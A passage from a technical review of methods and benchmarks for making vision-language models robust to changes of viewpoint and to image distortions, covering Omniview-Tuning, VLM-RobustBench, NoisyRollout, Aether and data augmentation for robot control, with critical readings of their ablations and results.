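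The other half of MVCap consists of frames from MVImgNet, a collection of videos in which the camera moves around a real object. This half includes only objects with at least 30 usable frames. In total, MVCap has about 4.6 million images of roughly 95,000 objects.

CLIP's loss needs a caption for every image, and writing millions by hand would cost too much, so Ruan and colleagues generated them with InstructBLIP, a VLM that outputs text. But InstructBLIP is also sensitive to viewpoint, the weakness the dataset is meant to repair. When prompted only for a description, it labelled the same couch a couch from some angles and a bed from others. Ruan and colleagues therefore included the object's known category in the prompt. The resulting captions still vary from view to view, but they agree on what the object is.

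### The cross-viewpoint loss

Let $u_{ij}$ be the image vector of view $j$ of object $i$, and let $d$ be the cosine distance between two vectors, which is zero when they point the same way. The goal is a small $d$ between any two views of one object. With 100 views there are 4,950 pairs per object, so comparing all of them would be slow. Omniview-Tuning instead compares a few views with a central vector, in four steps:

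1. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), the current model computes the vectors of all views.
2. For each object, the method computes a centre $c_i$, a weighted average of the object's view vectors.
3. It picks the $K = 5$ views that lie furthest from the centre.
4. During the epoch, every image-caption pair contributes to CLIP's usual contrastive loss, and the picked views also incur a penalty for their distance from the centre.

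The weights in step 2 reduce the influence of odd views. If $Q_{ij}$ is the set of the five views nearest to view $j$, then

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,u_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sum_{h\in Q_{ij}} d(u_{ij},u_{ih})}$$

A view gets a weight of 2 if its five neighbours are each at distance 0.1, and 0.5 if they are each at distance 0.4. The centre is therefore near where most views cluster, and an outlying view, such as a picture frame seen edge-on, hardly moves it.

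The combined objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \left[\mathcal{L} + \lambda \max_{|O_i|=K}\ \sum_i\sum_{j\in O_i}\max\big(d(u_{ij},c_i)+m,\ 0\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is CLIP's contrastive loss, $O_i$ is the set of picked views, and $\lambda$, set to 1, balances the two terms. The margin $m$, if negative, exempts views that are already close enough to the centre. The inner maximisation resembles adversarial training, but it only chooses among images that already exist, and it does so once per epoch instead of at every training step.

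Two further choices limit how far the model can move from its starting point. The text encoder stays frozen, and the image encoder changes only through LoRA additions of rank 8 in its attention layers. A small added module of attention layers, VIFormer, then transforms the encoder's output $u$ into $f(u)$, and the model uses the mixture

$$\tilde{u} = \alpha f(u) + (1-\alpha)u$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$, so the encoder's own output keeps nine tenths of the weight. For ViT-L/14, training updates 11.8 million of the model's 428 million parameters.

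### What the data and the loss each added

Ruan and colleagues ran the ablation on OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. The viewpoint score averages results on ImageNet-V+, its smaller predecessor ImageNet-V, MIRO (objects seen from many sides) and the part of OOD-CV with unusual poses. Clean accuracy averages ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-100 (very small photographs). The remaining column averages five other shifted sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

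| Fine-tuning | Viewpoint | Clean | Other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 81.9 | 56.8 |
| New data, usual loss | 56.0 | 79.4 | 56.2 |
| New data, usual loss, VIFormer | 57.5 | 79.9 | 55.4 |
| New data, usual loss, VIFormer, cross-viewpoint loss | 62.3 | 81.8 | 57.3 |

The new data with the usual loss added 2.6 points on the viewpoint tests, VIFormer added 1.5, and the cross-viewpoint loss added 4.8. In the experiments on style, by contrast, most of the gain came from new images. Ruan and colleagues argue that the new loss brings two views together directly, while the usual loss only pulls each view towards its own caption, and small differences between captions can become large differences between vectors.

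The 4.8-point gain should be credited to the new data and the training changes together. An ideal comparison would include a fourth run with the old data and the new loss, but that is impossible here because the loss needs several images known to show the same object, which ordinary web pairs do not provide. The ablation also has no run with the loss but without VIFormer. And because Ruan and colleagues mixed ImageNet's training photographs into the fine-tuning, the 2.6 points in the second row may not come from MVCap alone.

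Fine-tuning on the new data with the usual loss lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, and adding the cross-viewpoint loss recovered nearly all of that drop. The recovery is somewhat surprising because forcing vectors together can erase useful distinctions. Ruan and colleagues attribute it to the loss's focus on the views that deviate most, which leaves the other vectors roughly where they were. Their comparison with random views suggests that this focus explains only part of the recovery.

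### Are the worst views worth finding?

For that comparison, Ruan and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models with the same number of views per object but chose the views differently:

| Views compared | Viewpoint | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Random views with a random view | 51.9 | 69.7 |
| Random views with the centre | 51.5 | 70.2 |
| Most deviant views with the centre | 52.6 | 70.7 |

Choosing the worst views added 0.7 points over the fully random version and 1.1 over random views with the same centre. The untuned model scored 42.8%, so the random version achieved 9.1 of the 9.8 points gained. The 0.7-point difference may be partly noise, because elsewhere Ruan and colleagues report 52.4% on the viewpoint tests and 71.2% on the clean ones for what seems to be the same model. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the consistency loss itself, so a developer could use the simpler version with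 only slightly lower accuracy.

An earlier method from several of the same researchers, VIAT (Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training), gained far more from hard views. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied it to ordinary image classifiers. For each of 1,000 synthetic objects, the researchers trained a neural radiance field, a network that can render the object from any angle. They then searched for regions of camera positions where the classifier failed and trained it on renderings from those regions. When they later used the same kind of search to attack ViT-B/16 classifiers, accuracy was 29.1% without multi-view training, 67.3% after training on random views and 83.1% after training on the hard views found by the search.

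That test closely matches VIAT's training. On image sets that did not depend on a new search, VIAT's advantage over random views was smaller, at least for a ResNet-50: about 7 points on MIRO and 6 on ImageNet-V, but only about 1 on CO3D and OOWL, which contain real images. Hard views seem to matter most when someone searches for camera angles that make the model fail. Still, random views gave less than half of VIAT's gain over standard training on each of these four sets. Neither kind of view helped much on CO3D and OOWL. Random views changed accuracy by about 0.2 points, up on one set and down on the other, while VIAT raised it by 0.7 to 1.4 points, a small gain for a method that, by the later paper's estimate, takes around 400 GPU hours to tune a single ResNet-50.

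### Losses that the averages hide

The smaller models paid more for their viewpoint robustness than the ViT-L/14 averages suggest. These are the OpenCLIP results from Ruan and colleagues before and after the full method:

| Test | ViT-B/32 before | ViT-B/32 after | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1 | 59.5 | 53.2 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet | 66.5 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
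| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 | 65.0 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0 | 50.3 | 74.5 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.6 | 45.8 | 63.2 | 61.9 |

ViT-B/32 lost about 11 points on both ImageNet-R and CIFAR-100. The reported average over the five non-viewpoint shifts fell by only about 2.5 points, because an 8-point gain on ImageNet-O offset much of the loss. Clean accuracy for ViT-L/14 looks unchanged at 81.8% because gains on the two ImageNet tests offset a 4.5-point drop on CIFAR-100. The fine-tuning data included ImageNet photographs.

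The pattern fits the findings on style. MVCap consists of renderings and video frames, and ImageNet is mostly photographs, so the fine-tuning data contained few sketches or paintings. The smaller models gained coverage of viewpoints but lost some of the coverage of styles they had from web data. Mixing ordinary web pairs into the fine-tuning might prevent this, but Ruan and colleagues did not try it. They also did not run the ablation on ViT-B/32, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the data rather than the loss.

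The gains on the viewpoint tests should also be read with caution, because the training and test objects appear to overlap, although neither paper says so. MVCap includes IM3D, a set of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes built for VIAT. ImageNet-V+ also shows 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes, and the same group built it for the same paper. Without ImageNet-V+, the average gain for OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 falls from 8.9 points to 6.4.

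MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, a stronger starting model trained on 2.5 billion image-text pairs from the web archive Common Crawl, averaged 62.7% on the four viewpoint tests before any multi-view tuning. This was slightly more than OpenCLIP reached after tuning. Omniview-Tuning raised MetaCLIP's average to 64.5%, but the gain came almost entirely from ImageNet-V+, and the average on the other three tests fell from 61.4% to 60.9%. MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP may differ in more than their data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that better general web data can provide much of the robustness that the multi-view method adds to a weaker model.

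### From matching to answering

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two VLMs that generate text, use OpenAI's CLIP as their image encoder. Ruan and colleagues replaced it with a version tuned by their method. They counted a caption as correct if its main noun was close enough in meaning to the object's category.

With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 41.0% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 58.7% to 59.1% on OOD-CV's real photographs of objects in unusual poses. The 13-billion-parameter version gained 8.4 points on ImageNet-V+ and 1.1 on the photographs, and OpenFlamingo gained about 8 and 1 to 3. The repair therefore carries over from the encoder to the full model, but the large gains are on ImageNet-V+, whose objects probably appeared in training, and the evidence for a benefit on real photographs is weak.

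The need for a repair is better established. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models that answer questions about images. They cut the main object out of a photograph, estimated its 3D shape, rotated, moved or resized it, and blended it back into the scene. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual questions fell from 75.4% to 56.3% under random changes and to 50.3% under changes optimised to mislead a CLIP encoder. As with Omniview-Tuning, random changes were enough to cause most of the drop.

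Artefacts from the image generation could explain part of that drop, so the researchers filmed 12 real objects in the poses that the optimisation had found. OpenCLIP recognised all the objects in their natural poses, 51.3% of the filmed frames and none of the generated images. The poses therefore cause errors even in real footage, but generated images exaggerate the effect, at least for this model.

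Some commercial models already handled unusual poses well in 2024. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models rotated 3D objects without a background and offered two possible names for each. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. About half of the rotated images were ones that another network had misclassified, which makes the test harder for machines. Gemini's result shows that a VLM can nearly match people on this task, but Google has not disclosed enough about the training to identify which method produced it. Ollikka and colleagues mention different training data as one possibility.

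### Viewpoint in 2025 and 2026

Changes of viewpoint cause VLMs more trouble with spatial questions than with object recognition. *3DSRBench* (2024) asked spatial questions about the same 3D scenes from common and uncommon viewpoints, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 32.2% of its accuracy on the uncommon ones, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) photographed pairs of similar objects from two positions, each closer to a different object, and asked which object was physically larger. Models sometimes gave contradictory answers for the two photographs, and in every such case they chose the object that looked bigger in each picture. *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which asks models how far a task has advanced, found that most VLMs did substantially worse when the compared images came from different viewpoints.

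The choice of encoder may contribute. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the original CLIP and the DINO models held up well under extreme changes of viewpoint, while SigLIP2 degraded substantially. Qwen3-VL starts from the SigLIP2 encoder, so progress on other benchmarks does not guarantee progress on this one.

Newer work has also shown a limit of the consistency loss. An encoder that gave every view of a car the same vector would identify the car equally well from any viewpoint, but the vector could not be used to tell which way the car is facing. Omniview-Tuning reduces this problem by penalising only some views and keeping most of the original vector, but its tests cover only the object's category, so they would not detect a loss of information about orientation.

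Current models are already weak on that second kind of question. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLMs on pairs of views of an object on a turntable. GPT-5.4 was right 97.9% of the time about whether the object had rotated, but only 53.1% of the time about whether the rotation was small, medium or large. On the latter question, guessing gives 33.3% and people reach 88.9%. In three open models examined more closely, a linear classifier trained on the internal vectors did better than the models' own answers. The encoder had kept some of the information, but the language model was failing to use it.

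Their remedy, RotationCue, trains a small decoder to read the rotation from the frozen model's image vectors and adds the result to the prompt as text. It raised average accuracy over eight rotation tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points on three models, and on Qwen3-VL-8B it beat ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on new data can also bring large gains. *Ultimate3D* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.6-13B on synthetic images with questions about camera and object positions, and the model's accuracy at naming the camera's viewpoint rose from 30.7% to 72.3% on the project's own benchmark. That gain is much larger than the 2.6 points that MVCap brought with the usual loss, but Ultimate3D's training examples taught the same answers that the test required. The result is evidence that models can learn to report the viewpoint, but it is little evidence of whether their other answers stay the same when the viewpoint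 changes.

Another remedy is to give the model more views when it answers. In *MultiView-Bench* (2026), no model exceeded 34% accuracy with one view. All eight newer models improved with six views, by 25.5 points on average, while the five older models that improved gained 12.2. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) provides similar evidence for robots controlled by VLM-based systems. Camera viewpoint was among the changes that hurt their performance most, and systems with an extra wrist camera coped better than those with only an outside view. Adding views requires no new training images or new loss, but it only works where the user can supply the extra pictures.

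A consistency objective exists for answering models, but so far only for a simpler change of view, image rotation. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question and training reinforces those with higher rewards. The method, ConsistRoll, draws half of the answers from the original image and half from a rotated copy. Each correct answer receives a reward of 1, and both answers in a pair receive a bonus if they are correct and agree. Without the correctness requirement, a model could collect the bonus by repeating the same wrong answer.

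On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ConsistRoll raised average accuracy on mathematical and logical image questions from 50.6% to 52.8%, compared with the same reinforcement learning on unrotated images. Unlike Omniview-Tuning's ablation, this comparison changes the images and the reward together, so it cannot separate their effects. ConsistRoll also rotates only the flat image, which reveals no new side of the objects in it. But the reward only requires two images with the same correct answer, so in principle it would work equally well with MVCap's renderings, as long as the questions are about what an object is and not its orientation.

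## Distorted images: a benchmark and attempts to train against it

Blur, noise and resampling are much easier to produce than new viewpoints, because a short program can apply them to any image without a 3D model or a second photograph. Developers can therefore generate as many distorted training examples as they like. It is harder to find out which distortions seriously harm a model's performance, and whether training on some of them helps with the others.

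### VLM-RobustBench and its measures

VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues released in March 2026, tests 11 open VLMs with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main comparison uses the nine models that reply with only the letter of an answer and leaves out the two that reason in writing first. The benchmark has 49 image alterations, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings.

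The multiple-choice questions come from two existing sets, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. MMBench mostly tests what a model can see in a picture. MMMU-Pro tests expert knowledge and reasoning in subjects from art to pharmacy, with ten options per question. Saxena and colleagues alter the images but leave the questions and options unchanged.

Let $\text{Acc}_{k,s}$ be a model's accuracy under alteration $k$ at strength $s$, and $\text{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ its accuracy with no image at all. The accuracy drop $\Delta$, the visual gain (VG) and the relative corruption error (RCE) are

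$$\Delta_{k,s} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{k,s},\qquad \text{VG} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\varnothing},\qquad \text{RCE}_{k,s} = \frac{\Delta_{k,s}}{\text{VG}}\times 100\%$$

An RCE of 100% means the alteration removed the whole benefit of having an image. Above 100%, the model would do better with no image.

For example, Qwen3-VL-4B answers 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with the original images and 40.2% without them, so its visual gain is 48.2 points. The strongest upsampling (enlargement) lowers its accuracy the most, by 26.3 points to 62.1%. The RCE is 26.3/48.2, so this alteration removes about 55% of the visual gain.

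The ratio becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. The gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B gains 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro images, and the worst alteration lowers its score by 7.4 points, for an RCE of 104%. The model therefore scores lower with the distorted images than with none, but only by about one question.

### Which alterations do the most damage

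The table gives average drops in MMBench accuracy, in points, for the two families with three models each in the main comparison. Upsampling enlarges the image by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6. An elastic transform stretches and compresses parts of the image, and glass blur simulates the view through frosted glass. Solarising inverts the brightest pixels, and shot noise simulates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light.

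| Alteration | Qwen3-VL: mild | medium | strong | InternVL3.5: mild | medium | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic transform | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Solarising | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
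| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Upsampling and elastic distortion do the most harm at full strength, with a maximum drop of 33.9 points for Molmo2-8B under upsampling. Mild glass blur costs the nine models 8.1 points on average. By contrast, strong darkening, which cuts every pixel to a tenth of its brightness, costs only 1.6. (A separate breakdown gives 4.0 for the Qwen models, so 1.6 may be somewhat low.)

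Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is a sound warning against judging by eye, because glass blur that a person barely notices can do more harm than darkening that hides half the picture. But the strength of any one alteration usually matters a great deal. Mild alterations lowered a model's score by more than ten points in 2 of 378 cases, and strong ones did so in 38. In 30% of cases on MMBench, a stronger version did less harm than a milder one, but even a difference of one question counted as a reversal, so many of these reversals are probably noise.

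Glass blur is a real exception, since it does steadily less harm as its strength rises. Only the width of the blur is listed as changing. A wider blur may smooth away the jagged edges that confuse the models, which would make "strong" a misleading name for that setting.

The damage from upsampling is harder to explain. Enlarging an image smoothly removes no detail, yet the strongest version lowered every model's score by at least 26 points. Shrinking an image to 15% of its size removes detail, but the average score of each of the four families fell by only 5 to 10 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute the harm to interpolation artefacts. They suggest that image encoders perform poorly when the structure inside a patch changes, but they did not test this. The cause could also be that their code crops the enlarged image, or that the models' preprocessing handles very large images badly. Developers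 should find out which explanation is right before collecting training data, because better resizing code might fix the problem.

Some of the on-off alterations don't clearly count as input variations. Turning the image upside down lowers the MMBench score by 10.3 points, inverting the colours lowers it by 10.1 and mirroring the image lowers it by 6.9. Mirroring swaps left and right and reverses any writing, and inverting the colours turns a red car cyan, so the correct answer to some questions changes, and a model that gives the new answer is marked wrong. Saxena and colleagues don't report human accuracy on the altered images, so it's unclear how many questions remain answerable after the strongest warping.

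### What small differences mean

To keep testing 133 settings manageable, Saxena and colleagues used a 20% sample of each question set, or 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The published percentages are consistent with slightly fewer scored questions on MMBench (853) and far fewer on MMMU-Pro (324).

One point on MMBench is about nine questions. Under mild alterations, the models' answers changed from right to wrong on an average of 1.8% of MMBench questions and from wrong to right on 1.1%. At those rates, the 95% margin of error on a measured drop is about ±1.1 points on MMBench and ±2 points on 324 MMMU-Pro questions. An 8-point drop is far outside these margins, but the benchmark's one-point threshold for a harmless alteration is within them. By this threshold, 88.1% of mild alterations are harmless to Qwen3-VL-4B and only 73.8% to the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. The gap amounts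 to six alterations, any of which could have crossed the threshold by chance.

### Size, family and reasoning

Model size predicts little about robustness to image distortion. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B both lose more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of the MMBench settings. For InternVL3.5, the share is 9.8% at 4 billion parameters, 8.3% at 8 billion and 9.0% at 14 billion. On MMMU-Pro, the larger Qwen models lose more accuracy than the smaller ones, partly because more of their accuracy depends on the images.

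The model family matters more. Strong shot noise lowers Gemma's score by 12.9 points and InternVL's by 12.4, but Qwen's by only 5.1 and Molmo's by 5.6. Saxena and colleagues take such differences as a sign that architecture plays a decisive role. But the families also differ in training data, so the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

Mean corruption error, one of the benchmark's summary scores, should not count as evidence of robustness. It divides a model's error rate on altered images by that of a reference model, here Gemma. Qwen3-VL-30B ranks first on MMBench with 62.9%, but its error rate on unaltered images is already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so the score mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images.

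Having the model write out its reasoning does not solve the problem either. On MMMU-Pro, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B beats the version that answers directly by 15 points when the images are intact (50.0% vs. 35.2%), but by less than one point under the strongest upsampling (26.9% vs. 26.3%).

### Clear images with irrelevant content

Reasoning can even make a model more vulnerable when the image is clear but contains irrelevant content. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (June 2026) introduced Distract-Bench to test this. The researchers took 800 questions with images, mainly on mathematics, from existing benchmarks. For 100 of them, human annotators added a distractor to the image that was true, plausible and irrelevant to the question. GPT-5.5 used these as examples and wrote editing instructions for the rest, which an image generator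 carried out. Human experts checked every result and kept 506.

| Model | Original images | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9 to 83.4 | 61.3 to 75.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 |

Each of the six reasoning models lost more accuracy than its base model. To check whether the reasoning models were more fragile in general, the researchers applied ordinary corruptions to the original versions of the same 506 images. Under these corruptions, the reasoning models kept a slightly larger share of their accuracy than their base models, by 1.3 points on average, but with distractors they kept a smaller share, by 5.0 points. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make it easier to mislead, while barely changing its tolerance of blur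 and noise.

GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong written answers and 9% of its right ones, and the other models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This is consistent with models picking up the irrelevant detail and reasoning from it, but doesn't prove it. Harder questions may lead to both longer answers and more errors, and longer answers are more likely to mention the distractor anyway.

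Distract-Bench has no matching training method yet, as the researchers tested no remedy. It does expose a gap in corruption benchmarks, since a model could pass all 133 settings of VLM-RobustBench and still be misled by a price tag in the image.

### NoisyRollout: distorted images in reinforcement learning

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding heavy resampling, elastic warping, flips and blur to pretraining, but they did not try it. Others have trained VLMs with some kind of distortion. The most informative test of such training uses distortions the model did not see during training, since a model trained on Gaussian noise may have learned to handle only Gaussian noise.

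Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *NoisyRollout*, start from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for models that reason. Plain GRPO reinforces the answers that earn more than the average reward for their question. NoisyRollout takes half of the answers from a distorted image. One training step, for an image $I$ with a question $q$, goes as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image. The noise starts out strong and fades as training proceeds.
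2. Let the current model write six answers from the clean image and six from the noisy one.
3. Give each answer $o_i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compare each reward with the average of all twelve, which gives the answer's advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
5. Update the weights to raise the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lower that of the others.

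The last step maximises

$$J = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\min\big(p_i\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(p_i,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}_i\big),\qquad p_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid I, q)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being updated, and the clipping at $1 \pm c$ stops a single step from changing the model too much. This is GRPO's usual objective. Both probabilities are conditional on the clean image $I$, even for answers that the model wrote while looking at the noisy one.

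Suppose the model gets all six clean answers right but only three of the six noisy ones. The mean reward is 0.75, so correct answers have an advantage of about 0.58 and wrong ones about −1.73. The update makes the model less likely to repeat its mistakes on the noisy image. If all twelve answers had come from the clean image and been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

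Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way on 2,100 geometry problems. They tested it on held-out geometry problems and on five other benchmarks, four of mathematical reasoning and one of perception:

| Training | Geometry test | Average of five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 53.3 |
| Plain GRPO, 12 clean answers | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| NoisyRollout with constant noise | 43.9 | 58.0 |
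| NoisyRollout with fading noise | 54.9 | 59.2 |

The method beats plain GRPO by 2.0 points on the five benchmarks, and the gain ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 points over four random orderings of the data. It uses the same total number of answers as plain GRPO, so it adds almost no compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gain shrank to about 0.8 points.

These benchmarks consist of ordinary images, so the results don't show that NoisyRollout makes a model robust to noise, let alone to distortions absent from training. The method isn't well designed for that purpose, because the image encoder stays frozen and the weight updates never use a noisy image as input. Liu and colleagues present the noise mainly as a way to make the model explore more varied answers, and it did this better than the usual method of sampling answers more randomly.

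NoisyRollout also tests a more conventional form of data augmentation, in which the update for each answer uses the image that the answer came from. This brought no meaningful improvement over plain GRPO, even though it used the same kind of noisy images. NoisyRollout counts as data-centric because it leaves the reward and the objective unchanged, but its benefit came from pairing answers to noisy images with clean images in the update, which is a training decision.

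This recipe worked only with noise. Cropping and rotation removed so much information that the model's answers from the altered images earned no reward, and training broke down. This is a drawback because geometric distortions are among the most damaging in VLM-RobustBench. Stronger noise helped up to a point, beyond which geometry accuracy collapsed and then training diverged.

### Noise inside the network

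Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders*, add noise at a later point. Their method, Aether, leaves the pixels alone and perturbs the vectors $Z$ into which the encoder first converts the image patches:

$$\tilde{Z} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\eta,\qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

For example, with $\bar\alpha = 0.9$, the original vectors keep about 95% of their size and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Aether is a training-centric method because it changes only the computation inside the model, not the images or the loss. It resembles dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

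The argument for adding noise at this point is that the encoder's first layer makes pixel noise uneven. The layer multiplies the pixels by a matrix $P$, so pixel noise with covariance $\sigma^2 I$, which is equally strong in every direction, becomes noise in the vectors with covariance $\sigma^2 PP^\top$, which is strong in some directions and weak in others. Choi and colleagues measured this imbalance as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, which was 8.4 for pixel noise and 1.15 for noise added directly to the vectors. In a pilot study, an image classifier trained with embedding noise reached 82.3% on ImageNet, and one trained with pixel noise reached 80.2%.

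The gains for VLM encoders are modest. CLIP's accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet rose from 83.1% to 84.4% with Aether, but standard image augmentations alone brought it to 84.1%. AIMv2, another VLM encoder, gained 0.8 points and SigLIP 2 only 0.15. CLIP also became slightly better at matching photographs with captions, by 1.3 points in one direction and 0.7 in the other.

These results are all on unaltered images. The evidence for robustness is a set of example pictures in which an Aether-trained model's attention maps and reconstructed features still resemble those of the clean image under extreme noise. Choi and colleagues report no accuracy on blurred, warped or resampled images, so the title's claim of robustness has much weaker support than the gain in clean accuracy.

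### Captions as a second source of information

A corrupted image does less harm if the same information is available elsewhere. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, build a data-centric method on this idea. They divide the information that an image $X_V$ and a text $X_T$ provide about an answer $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_V, X_T; Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S$$

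$R$ is redundant information, which the image and the text both contain. $U_V$ is found only in the image, $U_T$ is found only in the text, and $S$ emerges only from the two together. Most training sets for VLMs put the important information in the image alone, so that the model has to use the image. Ryan and colleagues add a caption of the image to the text, which turns some of $U_V$ into $R$. A VLM writes the captions, so the method needs no human labour.

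They fine-tuned five models, with 256 million to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA. The training sets had captions added to none, 25% or 50% of the examples. They then tested the models on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, with three kinds of image noise at five strengths. Their measure was the relative change in accuracy:

$$\Delta P = \frac{P_{\text{corrupted}} - P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

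The models trained with captions were generally more robust than those trained without them. The method adds no noise to the training images, so the test measures robustness to distortions absent from training, but it covers only three types of noise and no blur, warping or resampling.

The measure also favours the method, because a model that relies less on the image loses less when the image deteriorates. Ryan and colleagues find that the captioned models do rely less on it. Comparing accuracy with and without the image, as Saxena and colleagues do, would show how much of the improvement comes from this reduced reliance.

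Results on HallusionBench, which contains misleading images and questions, fit this explanation. For the three smaller models, adding captions to half of the data cut errors caused by the image by 38% on average, but errors caused by the text rose by 15% and errors involving both rose by 43%. Accuracy still rose by 4%. The effect on ordinary benchmarks was inconsistent. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 16.7% to 35.0% on MathVista when half of the data had captions, but its accuracy at reading text in images (TextVQA) fell from 43.0% to 27.2% when a quarter did.

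In a separate experiment on detecting hateful memes, stability tended to rise with the share of captioned examples but collapsed when every example had a caption. The model apparently needs some examples in which the image is the only source of the answer.

### Where to use the altered image: robot control

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are VLMs with an added component that outputs a robot's movements. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, ran the clearest experiment on how distorted images affect reinforcement learning. They used a method with an actor, which chooses the movements, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. This estimate is the baseline for judging the actor's choices. The critic is needed only during training.

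They trained two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on simulated tabletop tasks. During weight updates they altered the camera images in one of two ways: by blending in a random ImageNet photograph at 50% strength (overlay), or by shifting the picture by up to 10 pixels. The robot always acted on clean images during training. The final test used LIBERO-Plus, whose changes to texture, lighting, layout, camera position and sensor noise were all absent from the training tasks. These are the success rates for π0.5 with the overlay:

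| Component that received altered images | Training tasks | Sensor noise | Camera position | Average of five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.2 | 40.7 | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Actor and critic | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Actor only | 11.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Critic only | 98.0 | 67.8 | 55.1 | 81.7 |

The same altered images raised the average by 7.8 points when only the critic received them, but made the model collapse when the actor received them. GR00T N1.5 also collapsed whenever the actor received altered images. When only its critic received them, the overlay left its average unchanged at 66.0%, but shifting the picture raised it to 76.0%.

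Grooten and Vanschoren think the actor fails because the altered images make it favour bad movements, which pushes too many updates past the clipping limit. Another probable cause is a mismatch between acting and learning, since the robot chose its movements from a clean image but the update calculated how likely they were given an altered one. NoisyRollout has the reverse mismatch, with answers from noisy images and updates on clean ones. It also broke down when the noise was too strong. NoisyRollout gradually removes the mismatch by reducing the noise during training, while the critic-only method avoids creating one for the actor.

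Because the main VLM stays frozen in these experiments, giving the critic altered images can improve only the reward estimates from which the actor learns, not the visual features the actor uses. The 27-point rise in success under sensor noise is therefore surprising.

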